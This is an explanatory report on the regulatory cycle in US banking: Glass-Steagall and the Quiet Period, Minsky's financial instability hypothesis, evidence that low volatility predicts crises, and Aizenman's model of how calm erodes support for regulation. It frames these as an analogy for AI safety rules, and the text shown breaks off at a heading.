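# Deregulation after long stretches of financial stability, and whether AI safety rules could follow the same course

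## Why banks are regulated, and the long calm after 1933

Governments tend to write their strictest bank rules just after a banking crisis. Legislators and regulators often loosen those rules during later booms, as years pass without another crisis. This pattern is called the regulatory cycle. In the best-known example, the US Congress rebuilt banking law in 1933 after the worst banking collapse in the country's history. Several calm decades followed, and by the end of the century important parts of the 1933 law were gone. Safety rules for artificial intelligence, most of them only a few years old, could come under the same pressure if serious accidents stay rare.

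### How a bank works and how a run destroys it

A bank borrows for short periods and lends for long ones. Depositors can withdraw their money on any day, while borrowers take years to repay the mortgages and business loans made with that money. A bank's capital is its assets minus its debts. This capital belongs to the owners and absorbs losses first. A bank's leverage is the ratio of its assets to its capital.

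In *Slapped in the Face by the Invisible Hand* (2009), the Yale economist Gary Gorton used a very small balance sheet to show what withdrawals can do. It represented a whole banking system whose short-term lenders were other financial firms, but the arithmetic is the same for deposits.

| | Before the run | After the run |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | 100 | 80 |
| Short-term funding | 50 | 40 |
| Long-term debt | 40 | 40 |
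| Capital | 10 | 0 |

The banks start with leverage of 10. Short-term lenders then withdraw 10, but the banks have already lent that money out, so they must sell assets to pay. A single bank might find buyers at a fair price, but when all the banks sell together, prices drop. The banks pay out 10 and lose another 10 on the fall in prices, so their assets shrink by 20. The loss of 10 uses up all their capital. With capital of 20 and leverage of 5, they would have survived the same loss with 10 of capital left.

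Depositors can run from a bank without knowing that it is in trouble, simply because they suspect others will withdraw first. Gorton (2019), in *The Regulation of Private Money*, traces the problem to what makes deposits useful, which is that people accept them as money without asking what backs them. Outsiders would find a bank's loans hard to value anyway, so when bad news makes depositors worry about what backs their money, they cannot tell whether it is safe, and a higher interest rate does not persuade them to stay. A run can bring down a banking system that could have paid everyone given more time. Gorton and Zhang (2025), in *Why Financial Crises Recur*, reserve the term "financial crisis" for a run on short-term debt that threatens the whole system, so one badly managed bank can fail without causing a crisis.

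One defense is for governments to require banks to hold more capital, which leaves more room for losses. Another is to insure deposits up to some limit, so that small depositors have no reason to rush to withdraw their money. The drawback of insurance is moral hazard, the incentive to take more risk when someone else bears the losses. Insured depositors stop caring how their bank lends, so a reckless bank can raise money as easily as a careful one.

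Economists disagree about how much this matters in practice. Several international studies found that crises were more likely in countries with explicit deposit insurance, but they dated each crisis from the government's intervention. Gorton reports that when the economists Boyd, De Nicolò and Rodionova looked instead for the sharp drop in lending that comes earlier, they found that insurance predicted government intervention but not the drop itself.

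Deposit insurance gives depositors less reason to monitor their banks, so officials have to do some of the monitoring. Supervision is the continuing examination of individual banks, which is separate from writing the rules. Examiners estimate what a bank's loans are really worth, assess its managers, and look for legal violations and risky practices. For much of the twentieth century, American examiners also decided case by case whether a bank had enough capital. Explicit capital requirements were introduced only in the early 1980s.

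### The collapse and the reforms of 1933

Until the Great Depression, banking crises happened regularly in the United States. Harvard Magazine's *A risk-management plan to help prevent financial crises* (2009) counts nine major ones between 1792 and 1933, roughly one every 15 to 20 years. The last was by far the worst, and it built up slowly. More than 600 banks a year failed between 1921 and 1929, according to a history by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which has insured American deposits since 1934. Few people worried, because most of the banks were small and rural, and many were thought to be badly managed.

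In the last months of 1930, a wave of bank failures led depositors across the country to withdraw their money as cash. Banks cut lending and sold assets to meet the withdrawals, which pushed asset prices down and weakened other banks. The FDIC counts 1,350 suspensions in 1930, 2,293 in 1931, 1,453 in 1932 and 4,000 in 1933, including some banks that later reopened. In all, about 9,000 of the country's 23,000 banks failed. By March 4, 1933, the day Franklin Roosevelt became president, every state had declared a bank holiday. Estimates of depositors' losses vary widely. The FDIC's yearly figures for 1930 to 1933 add up to about $1.3 billion, while testimony from 1935 that Gorton and Zhang reprint puts the loss for 1931 to 1934 at $2.1 billion.

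Congress responded by passing the Banking Act of 1933, usually called the Glass-Steagall Act after its sponsors, Senator Carter Glass and Representative Henry Steagall. Three of its provisions are most relevant to this report.

- It created the FDIC. Insurance began in January 1934 and covered $2,500 per depositor, then $5,000 from July of that year.
- It banned interest on checking accounts and let the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, cap the interest on other deposits. The fear was that banks competing for deposits would make riskier loans to cover the cost.
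- It separated commercial banks, which take deposits and make loans, from investment banks, which underwrite and trade securities.

Maues recounts in *Banking Act of 1933 (Glass-Steagall)* that hardly anyone objected to separating commercial and investment banking, and that the fight was over deposit insurance. Roosevelt opposed it, large banks expected to end up subsidizing small ones, and the president of the American Bankers Association called it "unsound, unscientific and dangerous." Opponents also had evidence from eight states that had set up insurance funds between 1908 and 1917. All of the funds had stopped operating by early 1930, and in the worst case, 70 percent of the insured deposits were never repaid. But public demand was overwhelming, and Glass, who had long opposed insurance, gave way and urged Roosevelt to accept it.

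### The quiet period

Bank failures almost stopped. Only nine insured banks suspended operations in 1934, and 28 failed from 1942 to 1945. Gorton calls the years from 1934 to 2007 the "Quiet Period" in US banking because the country had no systemic banking crisis.

He explains the calm by a mixture of sticks and carrots. Deposit insurance removed the reason to run, and examinations and limits on what banks could do were the stick. The carrot was profit, because the government let few new banks open and capped the interest banks paid on deposits, which made a bank license valuable. Fear of losing it gave owners their own reason to be careful, which may be why the moral hazard that critics had predicted did not appear for decades.

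There are other explanations for the calm. In its report for 1934, the FDIC itself gave much of the credit to emergency government loans, the improving economy, and the failure of the weakest banks in 1933. The crisis had also frightened bankers. By 1937 cash and government bonds made up about 52 percent of bank assets, more than twice the share in 1929, and by the end of 1944 they made up 79 percent. A bank that holds mostly government bonds has little need for safety rules. A writer at Econlib, an economics website, adds that unexpected inflation between 1933 and 1980 made debts easier to repay and so reduced defaults.

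This is an early case of the attribution problem. When nothing goes wrong, it is difficult to tell whether the rules worked or the danger was small. Fear among bankers can explain only part of the calm, because loans grew back from 16 percent of bank assets after the war to about half in the early 1960s without a crisis. Inflation is harder to rule out as an explanation. Gorton, who has studied the period closely, lists the absence of a crisis between 1934 and 2007 among the questions economists cannot yet answer.

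Economists also disagree about when the calm ended, mainly because of the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s. Hundreds of savings and loan associations, or thrifts, which took in savings and made home loans, became insolvent. Gorton leaves the crisis out because, although costly, it hit one group of institutions that all faced the same regulations. Harvard Magazine puts the calm at only about 50 years, which would end it in the early 1980s. *Postwar Financial Crises and Economic Recoveries in the United States* (López-Salido and Nelson, 2010) counts three crises before 2007, in 1973–1975, 1982–1984 and 1988–1991.

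*Systemic Banking Crises Database* (Laeven and Valencia, 2026), which covers the whole world since 1970, provides the most widely applicable test for a systemic banking crisis. The test requires both serious distress in the banking system and a large government intervention. By that test, the United States had a borderline crisis in 1988 and a full one starting in 2007. The bank failures of March 2023 do not qualify, because emergency lending peaked at about 1 percent of bank liabilities, below the 5 percent threshold. The United States has therefore been in a second quiet period since the 2007 crisis ended.

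Congress loosened the rules for thrifts in the early 1980s, which Gorton's dating places in the middle of a long calm. López-Salido and Nelson's dating places it shortly after one crisis and just before or during the next, which makes it much harder to blame the loosening on complacency.

### What counts as loosening

A legislature can weaken a rule by repealing it. A regulator can do so less visibly by reinterpreting the rule leniently, examining banks less strictly, or leaving a new activity outside the rule. The broadest definition of regulatory weakening in recent use comes from *Booms and Busts and the Regulatory Cycle* (Barr, 2025), a speech Michael Barr gave in July 2025 as a governor of the Federal Reserve. His definition includes both deliberate deregulation and "failure of the regulatory framework to keep up with changing circumstances."

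Barr's history depends on the second half of that definition. In the 1920s, he argues, banks moved into real estate lending and the securities business while capital requirements stayed the same. Few of the old rules had been repealed, but they no longer suited what banks were doing. The thrift crisis involved active deregulation, and the 2008 crisis involved both active deregulation and outdated rules. Barr also cites research which found that during the Depression, banks failed less often in states with stronger rules, such as higher capital requirements. This evidence is useful because it compares banks in the same slump, although states with strict rules may have differed in other ways.

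In the Brookings transcript *Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr* (2025), the host described Barr as a persistent advocate of tougher financial regulation. He had given up the Federal Reserve's top supervisory post five months earlier to avoid a fight with the Trump administration.

The definition is still the right one for this subject, since a rule that no longer covers the risky activity protects nobody. But finance is always changing, so after any crisis someone can find a rule that had failed to keep up. If every such gap counts as loosening, then loosening comes before every crisis by definition, and the theory cannot be proved wrong. A fair test has to separate deliberate loosening from drift, and include cases where rules fell behind and no crisis followed.

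### A ratchet or a cycle

The American record on bank regulation looks more like a cycle than a ratchet, at least in outline. If the rules worked like a ratchet, each calm period would weaken them and no crisis would restore them, but Congress tightened them after 1933, again after the thrift crisis and again after 2008.

The word "ratchet" can mislead here, because the economic historian Robert Higgs made it known for the opposite claim, that government grows during crises and does not shrink back to its old size afterwards. The Banking Act of 1933 provides evidence for both claims. Deposit insurance has grown as Higgs would predict, with its limit rising from $2,500 to $250,000. The separation of commercial from investment banking lasted until 1999, when Congress repealed the limits on affiliations between banks and securities firms. One likely reason for the difference is that banks benefit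 from deposit insurance, whereas the separation closed off a line of business. Gorton and Zhang note that banks, once skeptical, now broadly support deposit insurance, which makes it cheaper for them to borrow.

Some legal scholars welcome part of the loosening. *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021) describes a group, including Roberta Romano, who argue that Congress passes major financial laws in a panic, under pressure from angry voters, and so passes bad ones. If they are right, some of the deregulation that looks like forgetting past crises is the repair of bad laws. The events of 1933 support them only in part. The House passed the emergency banking bill of March 9 after 40 minutes of debate, when Steagall reportedly had the only copy in the chamber. But Congress had received some 150 proposals for deposit insurance since 1886.

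Barr explains the cycle by saying that as memories of a crisis fade, rules come to look like a needless burden and the industry's lobbying meets less resistance. In this account, calm makes banking seem less dangerous, which weakens support for rules. Looser rules then lead to more risk, and eventually to a crisis. Each of these steps can fail separately. Legislators may loosen rules because banks are in distress, as they did for the thrifts, rather than because everyone feels safe. Looser rules may not lead to much more risk. Calm may also lead directly to more risk, as the economist Hyman Minsky argued, so a crisis could come even if the rules hadn't changed.

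## How calm leads lenders and borrowers to take more risk

Hyman Minsky argued that prosperity makes a capitalist economy fragile. After years with few failures, lenders and borrowers take on more debt, which eventually makes a crisis possible. He called this the financial instability hypothesis and briefly summarized it late in his career in a paper of the same name (Minsky, 1992).

Minsky started from the fact that a loan exchanges money today for money later. A firm borrows to buy a factory and promises to repay out of profits it has not yet made. Before the bank agrees, the two sides negotiate over how large those profits are likely to be. Minsky described the businessman as enthusiastic about the forecasts and the banker as skeptical of them. After a long run of good years, the banker has less reason to be skeptical.

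### Hedge, speculative and Ponzi finance

Minsky sorted borrowers into three groups by comparing their income with the interest and principal they owe. The principal is the borrowed sum itself.

- A hedge borrower earns enough to pay both.
- A speculative borrower earns enough to pay the interest but not all the principal due, and so needs new loans to repay old ones.
- A Ponzi borrower cannot cover even the interest, and has to borrow more or sell assets to pay it.

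The same firm can pass through all three groups, as a made-up example shows.

| | Income | Interest due | Principal due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 12 | 5 | 5 | Hedge: pays everything and keeps 2 |
| Interest rises | 12 | 8 | 5 | Speculative: pays the interest, but must borrow 1 to repay the principal |
| Income then falls | 7 | 8 | 5 | Ponzi: must borrow 1 for interest and 5 for principal |

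The firm comes to depend more on lenders without any new decision by its managers. At the start it needs no new loans. Once interest rises, it needs someone to lend it 1. After its income falls, it has to replace all 5 of the maturing principal with new debt and borrow another 1, so its total debt grows.

The name comes from Charles Ponzi, a swindler who paid his earlier investors with money from later ones, but a Ponzi borrower in Minsky's sense may be perfectly honest. A developer who borrows to pay interest until a building sells is one example. Banks belong in the speculative group, because they rely on new funding to repay old funding. (Minsky's paper calls them hedge units, evidently by a slip.)

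Minsky then stated two theorems, which the paper does not prove. The first is that an economy is stable under some patterns of financing and unstable under others. If hedge borrowers dominate, most firms can absorb a rise in interest rates and keep paying their debts. If there are many speculative and Ponzi borrowers, the same rise forces some of them to sell assets, which lowers prices and puts other borrowers in difficulty. The second theorem is that during long prosperity, an economy moves from stable patterns of financing to unstable ones.

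### Why success shrinks the margin of safety

The second theorem depends on changes in the margin of safety, the gap between a borrower's income and the payments it owes. The firm in the example starts with income of 12 and payments of 10, so it can lose a sixth of its income before it needs a new loan. Suppose that after a calm decade its bank lets the payments rise to 11.5. The firm would then need a new loan if its income fell by just over 4 percent.

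Nobody can calculate the right margin of safety, because it depends on the future. Tymoigne (2006), in *The Minskyan System, Part I*, pieced together from Minsky's many writings how bankers choose one. They follow a convention, a shared view of how much debt is safe, and judge it by recent experience. When borrowers keep repaying, a loan officer forecasts higher incomes for them and feels surer of the forecast. Both changes justify a smaller margin. Minsky thought that even loan officers who used economic forecasts were strongly influenced by how their existing loans were doing.

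Competition then spreads the smaller margin from bank to bank. Tymoigne quotes Wojnilower, who advised commercial banks in the 1960s and recalled that clients often asked him how far they could safely go in breaching traditional standards. He always told them to stay with the majority. The Federal Reserve might punish a bank that went first, while a bank that lagged would lose market share. The banks in the middle were safe, because regulators could not punish all of them without hurting the whole economy.

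New lending also helps make earlier lending look wise. Minsky borrowed a theory of profits from the economist Michał Kalecki. In its simplest version, total profits in an economy equal total investment. When banks lend more freely, firms invest more, so profits rise and earlier borrowers can repay more easily. Bankers take this as evidence that they were right to lend more freely, although their own lending produced some of that evidence.

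Minsky described one way in which such a boom ends. When inflation rises, the authorities tighten credit. Speculative borrowers then become Ponzi borrowers, and existing Ponzi borrowers quickly lose their capital. Firms that are short of cash sell assets, and because many sell at once, prices are likely to collapse, as they do when a whole banking system faces a run.

None of this requires a mania. Tymoigne shows that Minsky gave irrational euphoria a small part, although critics, including Ben Bernanke, who later chaired the Federal Reserve, had read him as relying on it. Minsky thought euphoric periods were too short to explain a weakening that took many years, and that they mainly hastened the end. He did expect people to forget, writing in 1975 that "success breeds daring, and over time the memory of past disaster is eroded" (quoted in Vercelli, 2009, *Minsky Moments, Russell Chickens,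 and Gray Swans*).

### The part government plays

Minsky did not think every boom had to end in a depression. In a fuller version of his profit equation, total profits equal investment plus the government's deficit. When private investment drops in a recession and the government runs a deficit, firms still earn money to pay their debts. He believed this made a collapse like that of 1929 to 1933 much less likely but also led to more inflation. He concluded that the business cycles of history came from both the economy's internal dynamics and the interventions and regulations meant to contain them.

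Minsky had examined those interventions a year earlier with the Italian economist Piero Ferri, in *Market Processes and Thwarting Systems* (Ferri and Minsky, 1991). The paper starts from the old view that the economy produces instability by itself, whereas economists such as Milton Friedman and Robert Lucas thought that it tends toward balance until an outside shock disturbs it. Ferri and Minsky asked why severe instability is nevertheless rare. They answered that customs, institutions and government agencies, which they called "thwarting systems," interrupt the instability before it goes too far. For example, when a central bank lends to other banks in a panic, its loans keep asset prices from falling as far as they otherwise would.

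Thwarting systems lose their force over time. A rule that has any effect stops someone from doing something profitable, so the people it binds believe they would earn more without it. They learn how the rule works, change their behavior and look for ways around it. Ferri and Minsky therefore expected any set of policies to succeed only temporarily. They wrote that "there is no automatic pilot for an economy," so officials have to keep adjusting the rules.

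A policy can also become harmful without changing. Ferri and Minsky's example was a common understanding in postwar America that wages should rise each year by productivity growth plus inflation, or about 3 percent in real terms. For two decades this kept workers' spending strong and helped prevent slumps. Then, in 1968 and 1969, wages rose by more than the formula allowed. Prices then rose too, and from then on the formula added each year's inflation to the next year's wages.

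They saw a similar danger in confidence. The belief that the authorities will prevent a depression is stabilizing, because people who hold it do not panic. They warned that the same attitude could be destabilizing in other situations.

### Two later models

Minsky wrote mostly in words, and economists have since built formal models that reach similar conclusions. The best known result is the "volatility paradox" in Brunnermeier and Sannikov's *A Macroeconomic Model with a Financial Sector*. In their model, experts run businesses more productively than households do, but have to borrow from households to do it. When experts suffer large losses, they have to sell assets to households, who pay less for them, and the lower prices cause further losses. Experts can protect themselves by keeping a cushion of their own wealth, but they are impatient and would rather spend their profits.

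If the world outside the financial system becomes safer, experts pay themselves more and keep a thinner cushion, so their leverage rises and a smaller shock can start the cycle of forced sales. Brunnermeier and Sannikov calculated what happens when outside risk falls from 10 percent to 0.1 percent. The largest volatility that the system generated by itself hardly changed, going from 6.64 percent to 6.33 percent. The share of time in which experts had been forced to give up some of their assets fell from about 14 percent to about 3 percent. The calmer world was safer in their model, but by much less than the drop in outside risk would suggest.

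The experts in this model fully understand the risks and know that a crisis may come. If real bankers behave the same way, reminding them of past crises would do little good, because they have not forgotten them.

Bhattacharya, Goodhart and colleagues (2015), in *A reconsideration of Minsky's financial instability hypothesis*, assumed instead that investors do not know how risky the economy is and have to learn it from experience. An example with invented numbers shows how such learning works. A lender thinks a certain kind of loan is equally likely to have a 1 percent or a 10 percent chance of going bad each year, so the lender's average estimate is 5.5 percent. After ten years without a bad year, the lender should put the probability of the safer case at 72 percent, which lowers the estimate to 3.5 percent. After twenty such years, it is about 2.2 percent. The lender has reasoned correctly,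 but if the true figure is 10 percent, the estimate has moved steadily further from it.

Investors who learn like this borrow more in good times and move into projects they would once have considered too risky. When bad news comes, the resulting defaults are worse than they would have been after a less prosperous period. An earlier version of the paper, *Minsky's Financial Instability Hypothesis and the Leverage Cycle*, adds that common measures of market risk do not reveal the problem, because the same optimism distorts them. One such measure is the VIX, which tracks how much investors expect American stock prices to move.

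### A test on two centuries of data

A model can show that calm could lead to crises, but testing whether it tends to requires historical data. *Learning from History* (Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer, 2018) uses up to 211 years of stock prices from 60 countries, starting in 1800 for Britain and the United States. It matches these prices with 259 banking crises within its sample, taken from a list by the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff.

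They calculated volatility for each country and year as the amount that inflation-adjusted monthly stock returns varied over 12 months. Because the normal level of volatility differs across times and places, they compared each year's volatility with a slowly moving trend for that country. They estimated the trend from past data only, because investors at the time could not have known the future. Then they separated the years above the trend from the years below it, and averaged each kind of deviation over the previous five years.

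Unusually low volatility predicted crises after accounting for national income, inflation, public debt and political institutions, but the level of volatility did not. When volatility had been 1 percentage point below its trend over five years, the chance of a banking crisis starting in a given year was about 1.01 percentage points higher. That is a large increase, since the chance in an average country was 2.9 percent a year.

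The effect was weaker over shorter periods, at 0.64 points for one year of low volatility and 0.68 for two, which fits the idea that people need time to change their expectations and build up debt. It was also weaker over ten years, at 0.84 points, and over eleven years it was no longer statistically significant. Danielsson and colleagues suggest that after enough years of calm, people start to see it as normal and stop adding risk in response.

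In data on 37 countries since the 1960s, unusually heavy lending followed long periods of low volatility. Leverage in the financial sector also rose, although that result is based on only 118 observations.

A score called the AUROC measures how well low volatility works as a warning sign. If one case in which a crisis began and one in which none did are picked at random, the score is the probability that the indicator rates the crisis case as riskier. A coin toss would score 50 percent and a perfect indicator 100 percent. Low volatility scored 76 percent. On a smaller sample that other researchers had used to study lending booms, it scored 80 percent alone and 85 percent when combined with credit growth.

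A score of 76 percent roughly allows a warning system to catch 70 percent of crises while giving a false alarm in 30 percent of other years, so it should not be read as the share of crises that low volatility predicts. Because crises are rare, only about one alarm in 15 from even this fairly good indicator would come before a crisis. Many existing indicators have a worse problem, according to *Low risk as a predictor of financial crises* (Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer, 2018). They react to market turmoil, so they signal danger only when a crisis has already begun.

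The study measures unusual calm in the stock market over a few years, not decades without a banking crisis, which limits what its results can show about the history of regulation. Between 1949 and 1972, when governments regulated finance heavily and restricted the movement of money between countries, volatility fell and the sample contains no banking crises. An earlier version of the study, *Learning from History* (Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer, 2016), reported that volatility had a stronger effect where financial markets were more prominent and less regulated. This is some evidence that rules can stop calm from leading to crises, though the effect of regulation is hard to separate from that of market prominence. Before 1914, governments barely regulated financial markets, but stock markets were also small, and low volatility did not predict crises.

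The result also depends on which crises and years the researchers include. It disappeared when they used Christina and David Romer's list of crises, which covers 24 rich countries from 1967 to 2006. It also disappeared when they used the Reinhart and Rogoff list for the same countries and years, which suggests that the sample explains the change rather than the list. Danielsson and colleagues conclude that a test needs a long history and many countries. That is reasonable, but it means the evidence for rich countries in recent decades is weaker than the headline figures suggest.

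### Is the theory testable, and does bad news explain panics better?

Minsky's critics complained for decades that his theory was too vague to test. Tymoigne collects some of their descriptions, including "obscure" and "empty boxes." Vercelli, who admires Minsky, agrees that he never specified precisely how some of the main variables affect one another. He also criticizes Minsky's three kinds of finance because they sort firms into groups with no gradations and leave out insolvent firms that a rescue might save. Vercelli proposes replacing the groups with two continuous ratios, one for a firm's current payments relative to its income and one for its expected solvency.

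A harder problem is that Minsky did not say how long calm can last before it becomes dangerous. Gorton's Quiet Period lasted more than 70 years, which is a long time if stability is supposed to cause instability. A follower of Minsky can reply that the thwarting systems of the 1930s held until late in the century. But someone who credits every long calm to good institutions and blames every crisis on their decay can explain any possible history. The work of Danielsson and colleagues is valuable because it made a prediction that the data could have contradicted, although it tests only the claim about private risk-taking.

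Other economists doubt that earlier optimism is needed to explain panics. A recession or a fall in crop prices can be the bad news that starts a run. The period before 1914 gives this view some support. Danielsson and colleagues attribute the missing link between calm and crises in those years partly to the importance of farming, which tied banking crises more closely to commodity prices. They also point out that few people owned stocks and most banks were partnerships, whose owners had different incentives. Their data cannot show whether Minsky's mechanism was absent in the nineteenth century or stock prices were a poor way to detect it.

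The two explanations are compatible, however. Vercelli defines a firm's fragility as the size of the smallest shock that would bankrupt it, so bad news may set off every panic while earlier borrowing determines how bad the news has to be. Without new loans, the firm with payments of 10 could survive a recession that cost it a tenth of its income, but not if its payments were 11.5. The evidence since 1945 favors this combined view over a theory of shocks alone, which gives no reason to expect several years of unusual calm before a crisis.

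### From private risk to public rules

Minsky's hypothesis is about what borrowers and lenders do, and does not by itself show that governments will loosen rules when times are good. Even the paper with Ferri, which comes closest, describes private firms learning to get around rules and explains little about why legislators would repeal them. It does identify a motive for repeal, since firms that a rule holds back would gain from its removal, but their motive alone is not enough to change the law.

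Palley (2009), in *A Theory of Minsky Super-Cycles and Financial Crises*, tried to add the missing politics. He distinguished a basic cycle, in which borrowers move from hedge to Ponzi finance over about a decade, from a "super-cycle" that spans several basic cycles while thwarting institutions weaken. An ordinary downturn becomes a financial crisis only when those institutions are weak enough, which Palley thought happened about once in a generation. He gave three reasons why the institutions weaken: firms gain influence over their regulators, regulators forget why the rules exist, and new products fall outside the existing rules.

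Palley presented the super-cycle as an interpretation of Minsky, and noted that the 1992 summary left out this part of the argument. His three reasons are claims about politics and regulation, so data on stock prices and lending cannot confirm them. Bankers might take more risk after a long calm even if the public and its representatives still supported strict rules.

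## How years without a crisis weaken support for rules

People who remember every past crisis can still come to want weaker bank rules, because each quiet year is some evidence that crises are rare, while the rules keep costing money. *Financial Crisis and the Paradox of Under- and Over-Regulation* (Aizenman, 2009) models how these two facts erode support for regulation.

Joshua Aizenman, then an economist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, also explained the idea without mathematics in the magazine essay *On Prudent Regulation* (2009). In traditional Chinese medicine, he wrote, patients pay the doctor while they are healthy and stop when they fall ill, but Americans do the reverse with financial regulators, whom they regard as redundant as long as the economy is healthy. He called this a paradox: "the better the regulator's performance, the lower the demand for its services." Part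 of the reason is that nobody knows whom a prevented crisis would have ruined, so the people a rule has saved do not speak up for it, while those who pay for the rule know what it costs them.

### A vote on how much to regulate

The model begins with a country that has just freed up its financial system and can now have a financial crisis. Without regulation, people expect one in the next period with probability P. Regulation lowers that probability, and everyone pays an equal share of its cost. If each person pays a fraction ρ of income, the probability falls from P to P × Q, where

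Q = 2 / (1 + e^(υρ))

and υ measures how effective regulation is. Aizenman set υ at 50 in his numerical example. Spending 1 percent of income then cuts the probability by about a quarter, and spending 2 percent cuts it by 46 percent.

In Aizenman's model, 30% of people are certain to lose a quarter of their income in a crisis, and each of the other 70% has a 50% chance of losing the same share. These 70% are the majority, so they decide how much to regulate, and they consider only their own exposure of 0.5. Aizenman compared their choice with that of a planner who maximizes average income and so uses the average exposure, which is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65.

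Regulation is worth starting only if the first unit of spending saves more than one unit in expected losses. People also value next period's income slightly less than today's, by a factor of 0.95. The saving is therefore

0.5 × 50 × 0.95 × 0.25 × exposure × P, or about 5.94 × exposure × P.

This drops below 1 for the majority when P is less than about 34 percent, and for the planner when P is less than about 26 percent.

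| Believed chance of a crisis without regulation | Majority spends (share of income) | Planner spends (share of income) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.6% | 3.4% |
| 40% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 30% | 0 | 1.5% |
| 25% | 0 | 0 |

Aizenman published higher figures for the planner, 0.0415 of income at a 50 percent chance and 0.02 at a 25 percent chance. Those figures fit an average exposure of 0.85, which comes from swapping the sizes of the two groups. With the correct average of 0.65, the planner also spends nothing at 25 percent. The majority still gives up regulation too early, but only when the chance is between about 34 and 26 percent.

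The majority and the planner assume the same P, so optimism does not explain this gap. The majority spends less because it ignores the people who are sure to suffer. If those people were the majority, they would regulate more than the planner, since they would ignore everyone who pays for the rules but might escape a crisis anyway. Aizenman extended the argument to many groups in the version of *Financial Crisis and the Paradox of Underregulation and Overregulation* published in 2011. Under-regulation then follows whenever the median voter expects to lose a smaller percentage of income in a crisis than the economy-wide average. That condition seems plausible for a crisis that ruins some people and spares most, but less so for a collapse like that of the early 1930s.

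### Learning from quiet years

People in the model do not know the true probability of a crisis. They start with an estimate of a/(a + b) and revise it after each period with Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a belief on new evidence. The numbers a and b work like a record of a past crises and b past quiet periods. After t more periods without a crisis, the estimate becomes

a / (a + b + t).

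Suppose people start out as if they had seen one crisis in 20 years, so that a is 1, b is 19 and the estimate is 5 percent. After 50 years without a crisis, the estimate falls to 1/70, or about 1.4 percent. It falls even though nobody has forgotten the crisis, because that crisis now counts as one event in 70 years instead of 20.

The estimate falls more slowly when people start with more experience. If the initial 5 percent came from five crises in 100 years, 50 quiet years would lower it only to 3.3 percent. Aizenman concluded that a run of good luck does the most damage after an unprecedented reform, or when financial products are new and people have little other evidence.

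The same thing happens in the voting example. People who start at 50 percent on very little evidence, with a and b both equal to 1, abandon regulation after one quiet period. If a and b are both 10, they abandon it after ten quiet periods, while a planner with the same beliefs would keep some regulation until the nineteenth. The planner also loosens the rules as the calm continues, so loosening is partly a sensible response to evidence, but the majority loosens them too much and too soon.

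The formula does not explain as well why governments tighten rules so sharply after a crisis. If one struck in the 51st year, the estimate would rise from 1.4 percent to 2/71, or 2.8 percent, still well below the original 5 percent. Aizenman argues that some crises turn out to be far more costly than anyone expected, so people want more protection even if they do not expect crises to be frequent.

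Support may also weaken because people forget. Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, studied purchases of flood insurance across the United States. Purchases jumped in the year after a large regional flood, then declined steadily to their earlier level. In unflooded communities in the same television market as flooded ones, purchases rose a third as much. The pattern best fits people who update their beliefs by Bayes' theorem but forget past floods or never knew much about them.

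In Aizenman's formula, by contrast, every past crisis continues to count. If people forget older years, each recent year counts for more, so their fear should rise further after a crisis and then fade faster. Support for bank rules might then swing more widely than he calculated. Flood insurance is an imperfect guide to how voters behave, though, because homeowners buy it to protect their own property, while a single voter has little influence over bank rules and less reason to think hard about them.

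### How good regulation can look like low danger

The formula a/(a + b + t) is correct only if no regulation was reducing the risk during the quiet periods. When rules are preventing crises, a quiet year is weaker evidence about how high the risk would be without them. Aizenman used the formula anyway, so the public in his model is overconfident by assumption.

He dealt separately with a related mistake. Suppose people know how much regulation costs but cannot see how hard the regulator works. They see only a signal equal to the regulator's effort plus random noise. In his example, effort and noise can each be high or low, and all four combinations are equally likely.

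A hard-working regulator gets full credit for its effort only half the time. If the noise is high, the signal is so strong that only high effort could have produced it, and the public infers the truth. If the noise is low, the signal is in the middle and looks the same as low effort with high noise, so the public assumes average effort. When the public underrates the effort, it attributes the absence of a crisis to a safe environment and supports less regulation in the next period. A regulator that works hard to prevent a crisis now therefore risks losing the support it needs to prevent one later.

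In 1998 a group of private firms rescued Long-Term Capital Management, a large hedge fund, with the Federal Reserve coordinating their talks. Aizenman argued in his essay that people took the rescue as proof that private market forces could keep finance stable, and that the resulting complacency set the stage for the 2008 crisis. He offered no survey or other data on what people concluded, so this is an interpretation, but Alan Greenspan's early reference, as chair of the Federal Reserve, to "market-stabilizing private regulatory forces" shows that the belief had powerful supporters.

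### The attribution problem in numbers

An example with invented numbers shows how much difference it makes to ignore the effect of a rule that works. Suppose the world is either dangerous, with a 10 percent chance of a crisis each year, or safe, with a 1 percent chance. A rule cuts the risk tenfold in both worlds. People don't know which world they live in, so they start from even odds. Then 30 years pass under the rule without a crisis.

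| | Dangerous world | Safe world |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk without the rule | 10% | 1% |
| Yearly risk with the rule | 1% | 0.1% |
| Chance of 30 quiet years without the rule | 4% | 74% |
| Chance of 30 quiet years with the rule | 74% | 97% |

Because the rule was in force, the last row applies. Thirty quiet years were likely in either world, so they are weak evidence about which one this is. The chance that the world is dangerous is 0.74 / (0.74 + 0.97), or 43 percent. An observer who ignores the rule uses the row above and gets 0.042 / (0.042 + 0.74), or 5 percent.

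The two observers would give different advice about repeal, because the first expects a yearly crisis risk of about 4.9 percent without the rule and the second expects about 1.5 percent. Justifying the second observer's confidence would take roughly 316 years under the rule without a crisis.

The more effective a rule is, the less people can learn from a period of calm about the danger it guards against. If the rule prevented every crisis, there would be none whether the underlying danger was high or low. Someone who started out thinking the two equally likely would have no reason to change their mind, however long the calm lasted.

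Suppose a more skeptical observer starts with even odds that the rule does nothing, whether the world is dangerous or safe. After 30 quiet years, the observer's estimate of the chance that the world is dangerous falls to 31 percent, and the estimate of the chance that the rule works rises to 69 percent. The calm supports both the critics' view that banking is safe and the regulators' view that their rule is effective.

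But two of the possibilities can't be told apart by waiting. A dangerous world with a working rule and a safe world with a useless rule both have a yearly risk of 1 percent, so any number of quiet years is equally likely in both. Repealing the rule would raise the risk tenfold in the dangerous world and do no harm in the safe one. Telling them apart takes other evidence, such as the research Barr cites on bank failures during the Depression in states with different rules.

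### Do voters reward prevention?

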